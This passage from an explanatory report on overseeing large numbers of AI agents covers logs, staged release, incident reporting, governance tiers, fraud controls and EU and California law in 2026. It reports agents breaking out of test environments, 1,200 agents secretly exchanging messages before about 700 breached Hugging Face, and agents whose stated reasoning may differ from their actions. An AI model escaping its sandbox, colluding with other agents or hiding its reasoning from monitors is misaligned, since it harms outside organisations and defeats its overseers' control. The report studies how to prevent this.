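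Proof of personhood usually relies on an official document, a phone number or a bank card, which some honest people lack. It may also create a record of who owns which account, which endangers anyone who has good reason to be anonymous. People can also rent out their identities, so proof of personhood works best when the platform detects abuse quickly. In the earlier fraud example, a scammer made an average profit of $9.50 per contact. If he pays $50 for an identity and contacts 100 people before the platform blocks it, his profit falls only to $9 per contact. If the platform blocks him after five contacts, the identity costs him $10 per contact and he loses money.

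Once a company has found one case of a fault, logs help it find the others. In a *tamper-resistant* log, each entry can contain a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes after it. A participant can also sign its entries cryptographically. As Reid and colleagues point out, a signature proves only that the participant vouched for the record, not that the recorded action happened.

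With 144,000 actions a day in the log, people need software to search it, and they need a reason to look. Nobody read Knight Capital's 97 warning emails. The log may also be misleading, because an agent's written reasoning does not always match what it then does, and agents may write to one another in a private shorthand. Software outside the agent's control should therefore record the actions themselves, such as which files the agent opened.

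### Releasing models gradually and sharing warnings

In a *staged release*, a company first gives a new model to a small share of its users or agents. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents tries a new version on ten of them, which together take 1,440 actions a day. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 actions, it will appear about ten times in the first week, compared with about 1,000 times if every agent had the new version. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 actions, a month's trial has only a 35% chance of revealing it. A small trial will also miss problems that arise only when many copies compete for the same resource, or when a tax form changes after the trial ends.

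*Restricted access* limits a strong model to people whom the developer has vetted. This can give defenders time to find software flaws before attackers can make thousands of attempts with the same model. It helps only if defenders can also repair the flaws in time, and open-source maintainers have already fallen far behind. Restriction also shuts out honest researchers who do not pass the vetting. The defenders' advantage ends early if somebody steals the model's weights or publishes an equally capable model.

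Incident reporting is especially valuable when many companies use the same model. Suppose 50 companies have the same hidden fault, and each would take 60 days on average to notice it. If each company's chance of noticing is the same every day, the first will notice after little more than one day on average and can warn the other 49. But without a legal duty to report, that company has good reasons to keep quiet, since it may fear lawsuits or bad publicity, and a detailed warning can help attackers before everyone has fixed the fault.

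### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of advanced AI with measures much like these. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people learned to manage the dangers. They reject the picture of AI as a superintelligence that people must either align perfectly or confine.

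They also reject having a person approve every action. They say that in most cases the person ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the company loses business to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, least privilege, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. They think companies will mostly want this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

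Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies careless, but they consider this an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners skimped on safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. More recently, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and did well with its self-driving cars. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media did not follow this pattern, partly because it is much harder to trace harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

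Harm has to be traceable for liability to make companies keep their controls. Suppose a control costs a company $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm, of which only $500,000 would fall on the company. It saves money by dropping the control, even though society loses. If courts can make the company pay for all the harm, it will keep the control. But if victims can't tell which agent harmed them, or don't know that an agent was involved, the company will rarely have to pay.

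Competition also creates pressure to weaken controls that a company has already adopted. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent turn off its permission checks, presumably because the checks slow them down. This pressure will grow as AI does the rest of the work faster, because the checks will then take up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law).

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the speed of AI less of a problem. They argue that few tasks require superhuman speed, and that for those few, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools while people control the whole. This is a good answer for tasks that need fast reactions. But 1,000 agents will produce 144,000 actions a day even on tasks that could wait, such as processing invoices, because they are cheap to run. A narrow safety tool is also harder to build for an agent that sends emails, edits programs and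 moves money than for a reactor, whose temperature a sensor can measure.

Their case depends heavily on slow adoption. They expect organisations to give AI consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less important jobs, and they acknowledge that regulation may come too late if adoption is very fast. In 2025 they had seen no examples of such fast adoption in consequential work. Developers now rely on agents for so much code that most of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they could not keep up by reviewing it line by line.

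Narayanan and Kapoor also expect most risks to come from using AI rather than from developing it. Two cases from summer 2026 count against this, because the agents involved did harm before any customer had adopted them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the agents broke out of test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model attacked three outside organisations.

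Ordinary controls could still work. Most of the failures in this and earlier sections happened because a control was missing, switched off or badly connected, and better engineering would have helped. But companies may not install and maintain the controls unless they are forced to, and regulators may not be able to force them quickly enough.

### Where one operator's reach ends

Even a careful company can apply these measures only to agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers based on which rules two interacting agents share.

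Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. A company whose own agents process its invoices can set all their permissions, keep one log and switch them all off. But an organisation may overestimate how much it controls. For example, a shop that builds an assistant to serve human customers no longer runs every agent involved once a customer sends their own agent to talk to it.

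Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow shared rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each controls its own agents, but only the marketplace can see the overall pattern. This matters most when a company gains from a failure, because it then has no reason to correct its agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software. The programs could not communicate, and each may simply have learned that cutting prices was unprofitable. The marketplace or a regulator therefore has to look for such patterns. The marketplace can also require a waiting period before deals become final, which neither a buyer nor a seller could impose alone.

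In *open environments*, agents meet on the internet with no authority over them all. A company can limit its own agents and treat everything they receive as untrustworthy, but it cannot make a stranger's agent carry an identity, keep a log or stop. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but an agent that somebody runs on their own computer has no comparable issuer. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates that prove their identity until a non-profit project, Let's Encrypt, began issuing them free and automatically, but nobody has done this for agents.

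There is also no way to halt a fault that spreads across many platforms at once. Stock exchanges can agree on joint trading halts because regulators oversee them all. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought AI platform operators together for this purpose, and that a platform might not have legal protection if it wrongly stopped other people's agents.

### When the operator is a criminal

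A criminal running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, will not limit his own rate of use or report his own incidents. He can also retrain the model to stop refusing his requests. Every measure that relies on the operator's cooperation fails in this case, so other people have to apply controls when he needs something from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the criminal's own program connects the email to the list of targets and the stolen passwords. Email filters, browsers that block fake websites and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access can work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

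Banks can limit how much a successful fraud brings in. In the earlier example, one contact in 200 costs the victim $2,000. Suppose the bank capped first payments to a new recipient at $500 until the customer had taken several days to reconsider. If every victim realised within that time that they were being defrauded, the scammer's average profit per contact would fall from $9.50 to $2. Many victims of romance scams would take longer to realise, and the cap would annoy honest customers buying things like used cars. It would still make many less successful scams unprofitable.

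Platforms can require proof of personhood and limit how many strangers a new account may contact. Companies that rent out computers can check who is renting enough hardware for a million conversations, though criminals may use stolen accounts or their own machines. Software makers can turn on two-factor authentication by default and install security updates automatically, which would protect customers against human and AI attackers. These firms bear the costs while other people get most of the benefits, so they may do too little unless the law makes them share the losses.

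### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty of oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also sets a two-person rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

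These duties have not yet started. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and education, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many agents will not fall under the rules even then. An agent that ranks job applicants will count as high-risk, but one that pays invoices or writes ordinary software usually will not.

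Article 14 also sets no maximum number of agents or actions per overseer. A company could give one person a stop button for 10,000 agents, and whether that oversight was effective would be open to dispute. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the article's approach does not suit systems that developers intend to work largely without people. The Act as a whole is written for systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent's risks can change each time somebody connects it to a new tool.

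Other parts of the Act already require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that left their test environments. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to developers, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

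According to Stanciuc, the Commission is preparing formal proceedings that could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests, but people familiar with the matter said the incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage when a company runs its newest models in large numbers and with the fewest outside observers.

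California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Software would check each of the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms, and cancelling the registration would end the agent's authority to act. The register would help a victim find someone to sue, but it would do nothing about unregistered agents unless banks, shops and websites refused to deal with them. The researchers list testing the design as future work.

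Under *strict liability*, whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if they took reasonable care. This would give companies a strong reason to limit the number and speed of their agents. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could also deter useful deployment if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Correlated failure makes insurance harder. An insurer can cover 1,000 drivers because they don't all crash on the same day, but 1,000 companies that use the same model might all make a claim at once.

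In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the business scholar Tom Davenport (2026) goes much further and calls for a ban on large swarms of agents. He thinks people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and that no person or group could follow many more. He writes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. They found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to break into the site.

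Davenport is right that people cannot follow thousands of agents in detail, but limiting their number is a poor way to regulate them. One agent working 100 times as fast as a person can do as much in a day as 100 agents working at human speed, and a company could get around a limit of ten by dividing 900 agents into 100 teams of nine. That limit would also have prevented the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where a proof checker tested each step and nobody had to follow the agents. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI were not meant to be a swarm, so a ban would have covered them only if it applied to any agents running at the same time. Such a ban would also cover a chatbot running sessions for a million customers. A law could instead limit how many consequential actions a group of agents may take before a person or a reliable test has checked them, and require operators to show that agents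 meant to work separately cannot communicate.
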